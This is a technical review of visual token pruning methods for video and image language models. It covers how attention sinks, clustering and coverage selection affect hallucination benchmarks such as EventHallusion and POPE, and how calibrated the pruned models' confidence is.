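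*Rethinking Visual Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a compression method called SimpleComp. On multiple-choice tests, LLaVA-OneVision-7B kept 88.2% of its average score when SimpleComp cut its visual tokens to 1% of the original number, which is about 62 tokens for the whole video, or two per frame. LLaVA-Video-7B kept 84.3% and InternVL3-8B kept 86.4%.

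SimpleComp merges tokens instead of choosing which to keep. It adds each token's position in space and time to its vector, then groups similar tokens from all frames into as many clusters as the budget allows. It then averages the original vectors in each cluster into one new token, which takes the position of the cluster's earliest member.

At 1% retention, each remaining token in the kitchen clip would represent about a hundred originals. If the eight phone tokens fell into one cluster of that size, they would make up 8% of the average. If the cluster also included earlier views of the man's hand, the model would receive the averaged token as if it came from that earlier moment. The method starts its clusters from tokens that are far apart, so a distinctive phone might get its own cluster, but this isn't guaranteed.

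Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested SimpleComp on five multiple-choice benchmarks and no hallucination test. Their comparisons with other methods show that the percentage of a score retained can be misleading. With 1% of the tokens, VisionZip still kept 75.9% of LLaVA-OneVision's score, although only 2.5% of the original tokens had a close match among those that remained. With SimpleComp, 20.7% had a close match. Random guessing would earn about 24% on these benchmarks, or 40% of the model's full score. SimpleComp kept about 80% of the model's gain over guessing, which is still impressive for two tokens per frame.

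On the same five benchmarks, the models in Song and colleagues' audit average 53.8% without video and 75.4% with 32 frames, so they keep 71% of their score with no visual tokens. These models are much stronger than LLaVA-OneVision, which would probably keep less.

A selector can do well without using the frame's content. With 10% of tokens kept, taking the top-left token from each cell of a fixed grid within the frame preserved 94.9% of LLaVA-OneVision's score, compared with 92.0% for VisionZip. This could mean that VisionZip selects tokens poorly, that the questions rarely depend on which tokens are kept, or both.

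A video model can keep most of its multiple-choice performance after token compression and still do much worse on events. With VisionZip keeping 10% of the visual tokens, LLaVA-OneVision retained 92% of its multiple-choice performance. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the same model with the same compression lost a fifth of its correct yes/no answers about events and over a quarter of its accepted descriptions. SimpleComp retained less multiple-choice performance, 88.2% with 1% of the tokens, so its result doesn't show that nearly all visual tokens are dispensable.

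It doesn't show that SimpleComp suffers such a loss, since SimpleComp's tokens represent the original video more evenly than VisionZip's. The closest available test is of a clustering method that Kim and colleagues applied within each frame. With 10% of the tokens kept, it scored 55.99% on the yes/no questions and 35.43% on descriptions, worse than the full model but better than VisionZip. Running SimpleComp on EventHallusion would show whether it has the same problem.

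Du and colleagues leave the same question open. Their method kept 90.1% of LLaVA-OneVision's performance with 2% of the tokens, but they used the same five benchmarks.

### Other models, newer pruners and images

Kim and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model that merges neighbouring visual tokens before they reach the language model. It answered 364 of the 711 EventHallusion prompts correctly without further pruning, 328 with FastVID at 10% retention and 322 with VisionZip at 10%. These losses of 10% and 12% are about half as large as on LLaVA-OneVision, where the combined score fell from 376 to 298 and 291. The retention ratios are not quite comparable between the two models, because Qwen2.5-VL's 10% is a share of the merged tokens.

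FlashVID, a 2026 method that merges similar tokens across frames, did much better than VisionZip on LLaVA-OneVision. At 10% retention, it got 354 of the 711 prompts right, close to HoliTom's 360. Removing 90% of the tokens therefore does not have to cause a collapse on event tests.

Other groups have rarely tested whether compression affects hallucination in video models. *FoveaTree* (2026) warns that pruning may remove brief or safety-critical evidence, but it evaluates its pruning method on six video benchmarks, none designed to measure hallucination. *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* (2026) includes a hallucination test only for images. For video, it reports results on MVBench and VideoMME.

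Results for images suggest that the choice of hallucination test matters as much as the choice between a hallucination test and a multiple-choice test. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) reports scores for InternVL3-8B when only a third of its image tokens are kept. On POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture, FastV lowered the score only from 90.33 to 90.21. On HallusionBench, a harder test that includes illusions and altered images, the score fell from 49.80 to 42.95. Removing tokens at random before the language model lowered the POPE score by 2% and the HallusionBench score by 25%. Testing only on POPE could therefore make pruning appear to have almost no effect on hallucination.

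### False events or missed ones?

Kim and colleagues give only the overall yes/no score on EventHallusion, so even where the drop is certain, the type of error behind it is unclear. With VisionZip, LLaVA-OneVision could have missed the 53 yes/no answers it lost by accepting false events or by overlooking real accidents.

With VisionZip at 10%, LLaVA-Video may be saying "yes" too often. It got 184 of the 409 questions right, while random answers would get about 204 right, with a standard deviation of 10, whatever the balance of the answer key. The gap is large enough to suggest a systematic error, and a bias toward "yes" is the most likely one because "no" is probably the correct answer to most of the questions. If about 70% of the correct answers are "no", a model that ignored the video and said "yes" 62% of the time would be expected to score 45%, the same as LLaVA-Video. Answers that were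 neither "yes" nor "no" could also push the score below chance, so the score doesn't prove a bias toward "yes".

The description scores also don't separate invention from omission. Other evidence, including the ARGUS results for FastVID and VisionZip, points towards omission. For images, *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) reports that the share of real objects mentioned in long descriptions fell from 77% to between 51% and 65% after pruning.

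The yes/no results lack a breakdown by type of error. It would count, before and after pruning, how often the model answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", how often it answers "no" when the correct answer is "yes", and how often its answer is unusable. Anyone who has kept the models' answers could make these counts without running a model again. Separate counts for the Entire, Mix and Misleading groups would show whether the pruned model accepts more false events or has only become worse at noticing accidents. For descriptions, the judge would have to decide separately whether the text mentions the annotated event and whether it reports anything that did not happen.

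## Why keeping the most attended tokens can waste the budget

LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on questions about events fell far more with VisionZip than with HoliTom, although both methods select patches by attention. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to attention sinks, which are uninformative patches that receive high attention. They say VisionZip fills its token budget with the same few sinks in frame after frame, while HoliTom's temporal step incidentally removes most of them.

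### The same patches in every frame

A token's attention weights must sum to one, even when nothing it attends to is relevant. In language models, much of the weight in such cases goes to the first token of the text, called an attention sink, and removing this sink badly damages the output. Vision encoders also have sinks, but a selector drops them after the encoder has finished running, so removing them can't affect the encoder's computation.

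Kim and colleagues found the sinks by counting which patch positions HoliTom kept on EventHallusion at 10% retention, with and without its temporal step. Without that step, HoliTom kept a small group of positions far more often than the rest. In one video, attention stayed high at the same positions across consecutive frames, including patches 154 and 155. If the numbering starts from zero, these are the first two patches in the twelfth of 14 rows, at the left edge of the picture.

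They did not check what the frequently kept patches showed. They inferred that the patches were background because important objects tend to appear near the centre of a frame. That is probably right for most videos, but they defined a sink by its persistence and only assumed that it lacked meaning.

### From correlation to intervention

The first test removed temporal pruning from HoliTom and let the spatial step select more tokens to keep the total the same. Errors on EventHallusion rose substantially. Because the test changed the method as a whole, it can't isolate the effect of attention sinks. Temporal pruning also makes room for patches that change, which could help even if there were no sinks.

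The paper then counts the sinks, defined as the 10% of positions that the selector kept most often. HoliTom kept 384 sink tokens without temporal pruning and 66 with it, a fall of 83%. The paper doesn't give the unit, but 384 would fit a count per video, with 12 tokens in each of 32 frames. In that case, sinks took up about 61% of the 627-token budget without temporal pruning and 11% with it, close to the 10% that random selection would give them.

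Kim and colleagues describe this fall as correlated with the lower error rate. Part of the fall may also come from how the positions are defined, since positions that stand out because one version of a method keeps them often will usually look less extreme in another. Temporal pruning also keeps fewer tokens from any patch that stays the same, whether or not the patch matters.

In the third test, Kim and colleagues randomly removed a growing share of the sinks from VisionZip's selected tokens and replaced each one with the next token in the attention ranking, keeping the budget fixed. The more sinks they replaced, the smaller the loss on EventHallusion, and multiple-choice scores also improved. This is the best evidence for their account, although the test changes two things at once by removing sinks and adding other tokens.

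A follow-up test removed sinks without replacing them, to separate the effects of the two changes. It used only the top 5% of positions, because removing the top 10% would have left too few tokens. With half or three quarters of these sinks removed, the model did about as well as before, with fewer tokens. Performance improved substantially only when other tokens replaced the sinks. Sinks therefore seem to do harm mainly by taking up space in the token budget. Kim and colleagues also write that surviving sinks distort the model's visual evidence, but if that effect were large, removing sinks should have helped even without replacements.

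The experiment lacks a control that swaps the same number of ordinary tokens for lower-ranked ones. If that swap helped as much, the benefit would come from a wider spread of patches rather than from removing sinks in particular.

A cruder experiment points to the same conclusion as the replacement test. Kim and colleagues discarded the most attended 5% to 20% of tokens in each frame, then used VisionZip to select from the rest. This version did better than the original VisionZip at every setting, and best when they discarded 10%.

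### How SToP works

Discarding the most attended tokens outright can also remove an object that draws attention because it is relevant. Kim and colleagues propose Sink-Token-aware Pruning (SToP), which instead lowers a token's rank more the more persistently its position attracts attention. SToP needs no retraining and can be added to existing pruning methods.

It first adds up the attention score A that patch position i receives over all T frames:

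ŝ_i = Σ_t A_i^t

It then raises each sum to a power w, set to 1.1, and rescales the results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

s_i = (ŝ_i^w − min) / (max − min)

This is the sink score. The power slightly widens the gap between the strongest sinks and the rest. For spatial pruning, SToP subtracts a multiple of the sink score from the attention score in every frame, and the selector ranks tokens by the result:

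Ã_i^t = A_i^t − μ_s · s_i

For temporal pruning, it adds a multiple of the sink score to the similarity between neighbouring frames. The method prunes the token if

sim(i, t, t+1) + μ_t · s_i > τ

so a likely sink needs less similarity to count as unchanged.

Suppose the kitchen clip had only three frames and three patches, which show a corner of the wall, the counter and the man's hand. He looks at his phone in the second frame, and the selector may keep one token per frame. With w = 1 for simpler arithmetic and μ_s = 0.3, the scores are:

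| Patch | Attention in frames 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Sink score | Adjusted score in frames 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Counter | 0.30, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.30 |
| Hand | 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.16, 0.36, 0.16 |

An ordinary attention selector keeps the wall in all three frames. With SToP, it keeps the counter in the first and third frames and the hand with the phone in the second. Setting w to 1.1 would lower the hand's sink score only from 0.125 to 0.12.

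In the temporal step, HoliTom prunes tokens whose similarity to the next frame is above a threshold of 0.65. If the wall and the hand each had a similarity of 0.62, HoliTom alone would keep both. Adding SToP with μ_t = 0.07, the best value in the tests at 10% retention, would raise the wall's score to 0.69 and the hand's to only 0.63, so HoliTom would prune the wall and keep the hand.

Real frames need a smaller μ_s because their attention is spread over more patches. With 196 tokens, the average score is at most about 0.005. For VisionZip, μ_s is set to 0.03, so the strongest sink's score drops by at least about six times the average.

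A little algebra shows what the spatial step rewards. With w = 1, the adjusted score is

Ã_i^t = A_i^t − c(Ā_i − Ā_min), where c = μ_s / (Ā_max − Ā_min)

and Ā_i is the patch's average attention over the clip. When c is 1, SToP ranks tokens by how far their attention exceeds the usual level for that position. When c is above 1, as in the example, steady attention counts against a token.

### What SToP recovers

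The table gives the EventHallusion scores that Kim and colleagues report at 10% retention, in percent, without and with SToP.

| Method | LLaVA-OneVision-7B: yes/no | LLaVA-OneVision-7B: descriptions | LLaVA-Video-7B: yes/no | LLaVA-Video-7B: descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 63.33 | 38.74 | 69.68 | 44.37 |
| VisionZip | 50.37 → 60.39 | 28.15 → 36.09 | 44.99 → 63.57 | 21.85 → 38.74 |
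| FastVID | 49.63 → 60.15 | 31.46 → 36.75 | 55.35 → 62.59 | 35.10 → 37.42 |
| HoliTom | 60.88 → 62.59 | 36.75 → 39.74 | 65.77 → 66.50 | 40.40 → 45.03 |

On LLaVA-OneVision, VisionZip with SToP got 41 more questions and 24 more descriptions right than VisionZip alone, recovering about three quarters of what VisionZip had lost. The share is nearly the same on LLaVA-Video. On LLaVA-OneVision, the gain on questions is significant even if as many answers as possible switched between right and wrong (z = 2.1), but the gain on descriptions is significant only if no more than 149 of the 302 results switched. Both gains on LLaVA-Video are clearly significant, with z above 3.7.

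HoliTom gains much less, as expected if its temporal step has already removed most sinks. On LLaVA-OneVision it got seven more questions and nine more descriptions right, which could be due to chance or tuning. Kim and colleagues searched for the best HoliTom settings at each retention ratio and studied how the settings affected results on EventHallusion itself. The larger gains are less likely to be due to chance or tuning because they carry over to other tests. For example, FastVID's scores on the two parts of VideoComp rose from 57.37% and 58.10% to 68.38% and 69.75%.

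Clustering provides another check because it groups similar patches without using attention, so sinks can't bias it in the same way. When Kim and colleagues clustered the patches within each frame, the EventHallusion scores were about the same as VisionZip's at 15% retention but much higher at 10%. This fits the idea that sinks crowd out other tokens. If sinks take about 12 places per frame, 15% retention leaves 17 for everything else, but 10% leaves only eight. VisionZip with SToP did better than clustering by 18 questions and two descriptions. The difference in questions may be real, but the difference in descriptions is negligible.

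SToP can also make up for using fewer frames. Without it, VisionZip's score on EventHallusion rose steadily from 16 to 32 to 64 frames, but 16 frames with SToP gave a better result than 64 without it. At 10% retention, using 16 frames instead of 64 reduces the number of visual tokens from about 1,254 to 314, and the vision encoder processes a quarter as many frames. However, EventHallusion's clips are so short that 16 frames still cover them at about one frame every 0.7 seconds. In a video of several minutes, 16 frames could miss whole events.

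On ARGUS, which scores inventions and omissions separately, SToP made captions more complete with both VisionZip and FastVID but reduced hallucination only with VisionZip. With VisionZip, the omission cost fell from 80.57 to 77.29 and the hallucination cost from 56.19 to 52.42. With FastVID, the omission cost fell from 79.01 to 75.98, but the hallucination cost rose slightly, from 51.54 to 51.96, although the paper's text says both fell.

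On Qwen2.5-VL, SToP raised the combined EventHallusion score by 1.7 points with VisionZip and 1.1 with FastVID, roughly 12 and 8 prompts out of 711. Kim and colleagues suggest that this model already suppresses sinks when it merges visual tokens. If so, sinks may matter less for newer models that merge tokens the same way.

### Outliers, dead tokens and repetition

*SinkPruner* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies sinks by the length, or norm, of their vectors rather than by their persistence over time. In the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, most image tokens have a norm below 60, while about 1% form a separate group with norms of up to 250. These outliers receive the most attention from the encoder's summary token. They come from patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as sky or wall, and their vectors are very similar to one another. These findings provide some of the evidence about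 content that the video study lacks.

Filtering out the outliers before VisionZip selected tokens helped only modestly. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test for images, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 92.9% to 94.9% of its full score with 64 tokens, and from 89.2% to 91.8% with 32. The outliers make up about 1% of the 576 tokens, or six tokens, which would fill less than a tenth of a 64-token budget, while sinks in the video study apparently filled more than half. Either SigLIP produces many more sinks than LLaVA-1.5's encoder, or the 10% of positions that Kim and colleagues labelled as sinks include many ordinary patches that simply stay the same.

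The outliers may still contain some useful information, since averaging them into a single token gave slightly better results than deleting them. When Li, Hu and colleagues lowered the norm threshold from 60 to 30, the filter also caught many ordinary tokens, and the score on POPE fell from 78.5 to 10.7. On video, the complete SinkPruner method kept 98% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score across three benchmarks with 80% of the tokens pruned, but none of those benchmarks tests for invented events.

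*Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that sinks do harm just by being present. The paper sorts the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B into three kinds. "Alive" tokens carry image-specific information, sinks have extreme values in the encoder or the language model, and "dead" tokens are a large group of near-identical vectors with no clear link to any word. The kinds of token a pruning method removed did not predict how well the method performed.

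They then tested three pruning methods at 50% retention, preventing them from removing one kind of token at a time. Protecting alive tokens improved the average over ten image benchmarks by 1.1% to 1.3%. Protecting the encoder's sinks made no difference for two methods, which already kept them, and lowered the average by 0.2% for DivPrune, which selects for diversity. This small drop is compatible with crowding, since a few sinks take up little of a 288-token budget. It would be harder to explain if sinks misled the model.

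Protecting dead tokens raised DivPrune's average by 0.9% but made almost no difference to the other two methods. Each dead token receives little attention, but together they receive about as much as the alive tokens, so removing most of them may change how the model uses the remaining tokens. Kim, Lim and colleagues caution that this result does not prove that dead tokens have a function. It still weakens the assumption that a pruning method can safely discard any token without an obvious meaning.

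Comparisons with random selection suggest that the problem is not limited to sinks. *KiToke* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) averaged accuracy over four multiple-choice video benchmarks and repeated the random selection ten times. The last column shows results on CVRR-ES, which asks for free-form answers that a model grades. All figures are percentages.

| Method | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 10% kept | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 1% kept | Qwen3-VL-8B, 10% kept | Qwen3-VL-8B, 1% kept | CVRR-ES, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 10% kept |
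|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 59.1 | 59.1 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 51.5 |
| Random | 55.8 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 50.2 | 40.6 |
| VisionZip | 55.8 | 46.3 | 58.7 | 45.9 | – |
| FastVID | 57.0 | 47.6 | 60.5 | 48.5 | 33.8 |
| PruneVid | 56.8 | 48.6 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 48.8 |
| KiToke | 58.2 | 52.7 | 62.2 | 52.2 | 50.1 |

At 1% retention, every earlier method they tested did worse than random selection on these two models and on LLaVA-Video. On Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three, VisionZip never beat random selection at any of six retention ratios from 35% down to 1%. Attention sinks are one possible reason, because random selection does not favor them. But the version of PruneVid in this comparison, which clusters patches and does not use attention, also did worse than random selection at 1%.

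The results for free-form answers are less uniform. FastVID was slightly better than random selection on LLaVA-OneVision's multiple-choice tests but 6.8 points worse on CVRR-ES, where PruneVid was 8.2 points better. A method's lead over random selection on multiple-choice tests can disappear when the model writes its own answers. None of these are hallucination tests, and neither this study nor the one on SToP tried random selection on EventHallusion. If sinks cause most of VisionZip's losses on EventHallusion, random selection at 10% should beat VisionZip there.

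Huang, Xu and Li blame repetition in general. KiToke measures how common each token x_i is by adding up its similarity to every token in the video:

D_i = Σ_j exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / α)

KiToke then samples tokens with weights proportional to 1/D_i and merges the others into them. If a group contains n near-identical tokens that resemble nothing else, each has a D of about n, so the group's total weight is about n × 1/n = 1, whatever its size. Suppose the kitchen clip contained 60 such groups, one of which was the eight phone tokens. If 62 of the 6,272 tokens were kept, random selection would have about an 8% chance of keeping any part of the phone. KiToke would keep about one phone token on average, and no more than about one for the tiles.

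Measuring repetition across all frames instead of within each frame raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 50.8% to 52.7%, with the merging step held fixed and 1% of the tokens kept. Attention is still useful once a method has controlled for repetition. Adding attention scores to KiToke's weights raised the average from 58.2% to 58.9% at 10% retention. Repeatedly keeping the same highly attended content is what wastes the budget, and meaningless sinks are probably the worst case.

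### When the object that stays still matters

SToP's formula has no term for what a patch shows. In the worked example, the first row could instead be the unlit stove, which also stays in one place throughout the clip. If the stove received the same steady attention as the wall, it would get the same sink score, and the selector would drop it from all three frames. Yet the unlit stove is part of the evidence that the man did not fry the eggs, and questions about invented events often depend on details that do not change.

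No published test measures how often this happens. The nearest evidence comes from raising μ_s with VisionZip. Errors on EventHallusion fell as μ_s rose to 0.03, then increased slightly at higher values, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the penalty beginning to remove useful tokens. At 0.03, the gains clearly outweigh any such losses on this benchmark, but SToP could still do worse on a group of questions about stationary objects without this showing in the average.

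The danger should be greatest with a fixed camera, as in security footage. The penalty applies to a position in the frame, so when the camera moves, an object's attention spreads over several positions and none builds up a high sink score.

Whether the stove's tokens are kept also depends on the method that SToP modifies. HoliTom merges a static patch into its first appearance, so one copy of the stove can reach the spatial step, although SToP may still lower its rank there. VisionZip has no temporal step, and the penalty is equally large in every frame, so VisionZip could drop every separate token for the stove and leave only a trace of it in the merged contextual tokens. A filter based on vector norms would keep the stove's tokens unless they were outliers. KiToke would treat the stove's many copies as one group and give them a share of the budget, but at 1% retention that share might be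 one token or none.

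## Deleting the object a question asks about: a causal test on images

Kim and colleagues found that VisionZip makes fewer errors when other tokens replace attention sinks, but they could not tell whether those tokens showed the events in the questions, because EventHallusion does not mark which patches of a video contain the evidence for an answer. Some collections of photographs mark where each object is, and Tan (2026) used one to study pruning in *Does Visual Token Pruning Improve Calibration?* and a later version, *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*. In the later version, Tan checks whether the object in a question survived pruning, then adds or removes that object's tokens to see whether the answer changes.

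### Yes/no questions about objects

The questions come from POPE, a benchmark for object hallucination that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) built from 500 photographs in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Each question has the form "Is there a bus in the image?" Every photograph gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, from the most common objects in the whole collection, or, in the "adversarial" version, from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of a question about a refrigerator in a kitchen scene. Each version has 3,000 questions, making 9,000 in total.

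Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Some early models nearly did this, and MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in two of the three versions. A false "yes" is an object hallucination and a false "no" is an omission, but POPE's accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

Tan reads the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first word, adding together the upper- and lower-case forms. The model's confidence is then

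confidence = max(P_yes, P_no) / (P_yes + P_no)

which is never below 0.5.

### Finding the object's tokens

The photographs come from MSCOCO, a collection in which people have outlined each object. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main model in the study, divides an image into a 24 by 24 grid and makes one token from each cell, 576 in all. Laying an object's outline, called a mask, over the grid shows which tokens overlap the object, and comparing these with the tokens the selector chose shows how much of the object is left.

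Small objects can easily disappear. If a selector kept 64 of the 576 tokens at random, it would drop every token for an object covering four cells 62% of the time. The chance would be 30% for an object covering ten cells and 9% for one covering twenty.

In one of Tan's examples, the model is asked whether a photograph contains a bus. There is a bus, but the selector discards every token that shows it, and the pruned model answers no. In four similar examples, the model also denies that the object is there, with confidence between 0.86 and 0.97. Another selector with the same 64-token budget keeps part of each object, and the model then answers correctly.

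When pruning removed all of an object's tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 17% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 59% for the same questions without pruning. Its mean confidence was 0.82 with pruning and 0.80 without, so its confidence did not reflect the missing evidence. The unpruned model gets 87% of all POPE questions right, so these objects were hard to recognise even with every token present, and comparing 17% with 87% would have exaggerated the effect of pruning.

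### Which selectors lose the object

Four of the selectors (VisionZip, FastV, CLS attention and PDrop) rank tokens by attention. CLS attention keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the encoder's summary token. PDrop works inside the language model, like FastV, but removes tokens in stages, after the second, sixth and sixteenth layers.

The other main group tries to represent the whole image. Coverage selection scores a set of kept tokens S by

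C(S) = Σ_u max_{s∈S} sim(u, s)

The sum runs over all the original tokens u, and each contributes its similarity to the closest token in S. The selector adds tokens one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. Once it has kept one patch of sky, another adds almost nothing, but the first patch of a bus can add a lot. SCOPE multiplies each gain by the token's attention score, which combines the two approaches. DivPrune chooses tokens that differ from one another, and CDPruner does the same while also taking the question into account.

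The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B did on POPE with 64 tokens, 11% of the original number. The last column gives the error rate among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Selector | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Wrong at high confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 87.0 | 0.040 | 0.801 | 5.7 |
| CLS attention | 80.5 | 0.090 | 0.764 | 9.7 |
| VisionZip | 80.7 | 0.075 | 0.776 | 8.8 |
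| FastV | 71.1 | 0.214 | 0.674 | 23.7 |
| PDrop | 69.1 | 0.173 | 0.735 | 16.6 |
| Coverage | 85.1 | 0.025 | 0.810 | 4.6 |
| SCOPE | 85.4 | 0.032 | 0.815 | 4.9 |
| DivPrune | 86.6 | 0.009 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CDPruner | 88.0 | 0.007 | 0.819 | 3.4 |
| Random | 79.5 | 0.071 | 0.773 | 8.1 |

Accuracy falls by 6 to 18 points with the attention-ranked selectors and by no more than 2 with the coverage and diversity selectors. CLS attention and VisionZip score only about a point higher than random selection.

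In *Evading Visual Aphasia*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest why FastV does so badly. In two example images, they tracked tokens that received little attention at the layer where FastV prunes. Attention to these tokens rose in later layers, after FastV would have removed them.

FastV's accuracy also depends on how it is implemented. The first version of Tan's study reported 50.1% accuracy with 128 tokens, no better than guessing, but the later version reports 77.8%. The later version also describes a shortcut that sets the pruned tokens to zero instead of removing them, which gives the same 50.1%. The zeroed tokens still take up a large share of the model's attention.

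### Putting the tokens back

Objects that lose their tokens may differ from other objects in ways that also make questions about them harder. The selector may have dropped something else the model needed to answer. To separate these possibilities, Tan changed which tokens the model received without changing how many.

The main test used questions about objects that had lost all their tokens. Tan replaced up to eight randomly chosen kept tokens with the tokens that contained most of the object. A control replaced the same kept tokens with random ones from outside the object. If any change to the selection would help, the control should have raised accuracy too.

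A reverse test started with the tokens kept by coverage selection and used only questions about objects that still had some tokens. It replaced all of the object's tokens with random ones from elsewhere. The control replaced the same number of kept tokens that did not show the object.

| Starting selection | Tokens given to the model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS attention, 504 questions | As selected, object missing | 12.5 | 0.82 |
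| | Object returned | 61.7 | 0.77 |
| | Other tokens returned | 13.3 | 0.81 |
| FastV, 1,260 questions | As selected, object missing | 5.0 | 0.91 |
| | Object returned | 64.6 | 0.83 |
| | Other tokens returned | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Coverage, 3,567 questions | As selected, object partly kept | 83.3 | 0.87 |
| | Object removed | 33.1 | 0.78 |
| | Other tokens removed | 83.2 | 0.87 |

Returning the object's tokens raised accuracy over the control by 48 points for CLS attention (95% interval 42 to 56) and by 59 points for FastV (95% interval 55 to 64). Removing the object's tokens from coverage selection lowered accuracy by 50 points. These results are strong evidence that the missing tokens caused the wrong answers. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also changed an image model's answers by exchanging kept and dropped tokens.

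The table probably includes repeated questions. All three counts are divisible by three, as they would be if each version of POPE used the same questions about present objects. The 504 questions would then be 168 questions asked three times. Tan computed the intervals by resampling whole images, so they account for this repetition.

The lost objects were mostly small. Eight tokens make up 1.4% of the grid, but restoring at most eight brought back 91% of the average object's area for CLS attention and 87% for FastV. The model also does not need the whole object. Coverage selection kept an average of only 20% of each object's area and still reached 83% accuracy.

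With the object removed, the model still answered 33.1% of the questions correctly. It may have guessed from the rest of the scene, or used traces of the object that the encoder had mixed into neighbouring tokens.

Lost objects explain only part of the accuracy lost to pruning. With FastV, the 1,260 questions make up 14% of POPE. If the unpruned model gets 59% of them right and FastV gets 5%, they account for about 7.6 of the 15.9 points that FastV loses. The same calculation for CLS attention gives 2.6 of 6.5 points. The rest may come from objects that kept too few tokens, objects without a usable mask, and wrong answers about absent objects.

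The controls also don't rule out that tokens from a different small object would make the model more likely to say "yes", whatever the question is about. Most random tokens come from the background or from large objects, so they may not look like a distinct object. A stricter control would return a dog's tokens when the question is about a bus.

### What calibration can and cannot repair

A wrong answer does less harm if the model's confidence is low, because the software can then withhold the answer or retry with more tokens, as Tan also proposes. This works only if confidence falls when the evidence is missing. In the test, mean confidence with FastV was higher when the object was missing (0.91) than after it was restored (0.83). This is understandable, because the model receives no indication that tokens are missing.

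Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy on average. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, 15 of them in this study, and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 90% are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.70, of which half are right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

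ECE rises from 0.040 without pruning to 0.214 with FastV, but falls to 0.025 with coverage selection. In the first version of the study, which used 128 tokens, ECE was 0.016 for pure coverage, 0.023 for SCOPE and 0.051 for attention alone. The selection methods in each comparison kept the same number of tokens, so the increase came from the selection rule.

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. For a yes/no answer with confidence p, this raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power 1/T. Suppose a model wrongly denies that there is a bus with confidence 0.91 and correctly reports a dog with confidence 0.82. If T is 2, these confidences become 0.76 and 0.68. The wrong answer still has the higher confidence, so any threshold that accepts the correct answer also accepts the wrong one.

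The AUROC column in the table measures this ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling them apart. Fitting a temperature to FastV's own answers lowered ECE from 0.214 to 0.041 but left AUROC at 0.674. A pruned model can therefore look well calibrated on average even when its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

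Someone who adds pruning to an existing system might keep the temperature fitted to the full model. Doing so left FastV's ECE at 0.178 and raised DivPrune's from 0.009 to 0.038. Temperature scaling also removes most of the apparent calibration benefit of pruning. With its own temperature, the unpruned model has an ECE of 0.014, slightly better than the 0.017 for coverage selection. DivPrune and CDPruner remain slightly better than the unpruned model, at 0.011 and 0.008.

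A correction that used whether the answer was "yes" or "no" did improve the ranking, raising FastV's AUROC to 0.832. It could learn to treat "no" as less reliable because most of the pruned models' errors on POPE were false denials. This would not work for free-form answers, and it could make the ranking worse on a test like EventHallusion, where "no" is probably the right answer to most questions.

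Sampling several answers did not help either. On 3,000 questions from GQA, which covers everyday scenes, Tan sampled ten answers to each and measured how often they agreed with the model's most probable answer. This agreement predicted correctness less well than the probability of the most probable answer did. All ten samples came from the same kept tokens, so they could agree even when the evidence was gone.

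### The same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so the results could reflect weaknesses that later models no longer have. Tan repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-VL, keeping 11% of the tokens. In the table, "attention" means the attention a token receives in the encoder's last layer.

| Selector | 7B: accuracy (%) | 7B: ECE | 32B: accuracy (%) | 32B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 87.8 | 0.082 | 86.8 | 0.085 |
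| Attention | 82.3 | 0.124 | 78.7 | 0.151 |
| FastV | 77.3 | 0.185 | 64.8 | 0.265 |
| Coverage | 84.3 | 0.097 | 81.8 | 0.134 |
| DivPrune | 83.0 | 0.104 | 80.6 | 0.136 |
| Random | 80.4 | 0.132 | 78.2 | 0.166 |

Coverage selection is still the best and FastV the worst, but coverage selection now reduces accuracy more than it did on LLaVA-1.5 and no longer lowers the calibration error. Pruning also hurts the larger model more than the smaller one. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) likewise reports lower POPE accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL with FastV.

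When questions asked about an object present in the image, FastV removed every token of that object for 18% of the questions on the 7B model and 52% on the 32B model. The models answered only 5% and 18% of those questions correctly, yet their mean confidence (0.93 and 0.84) was the same as when some of the object's tokens remained. This fits the LLaVA-1.5 result, although the experiment that restored tokens was run only on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

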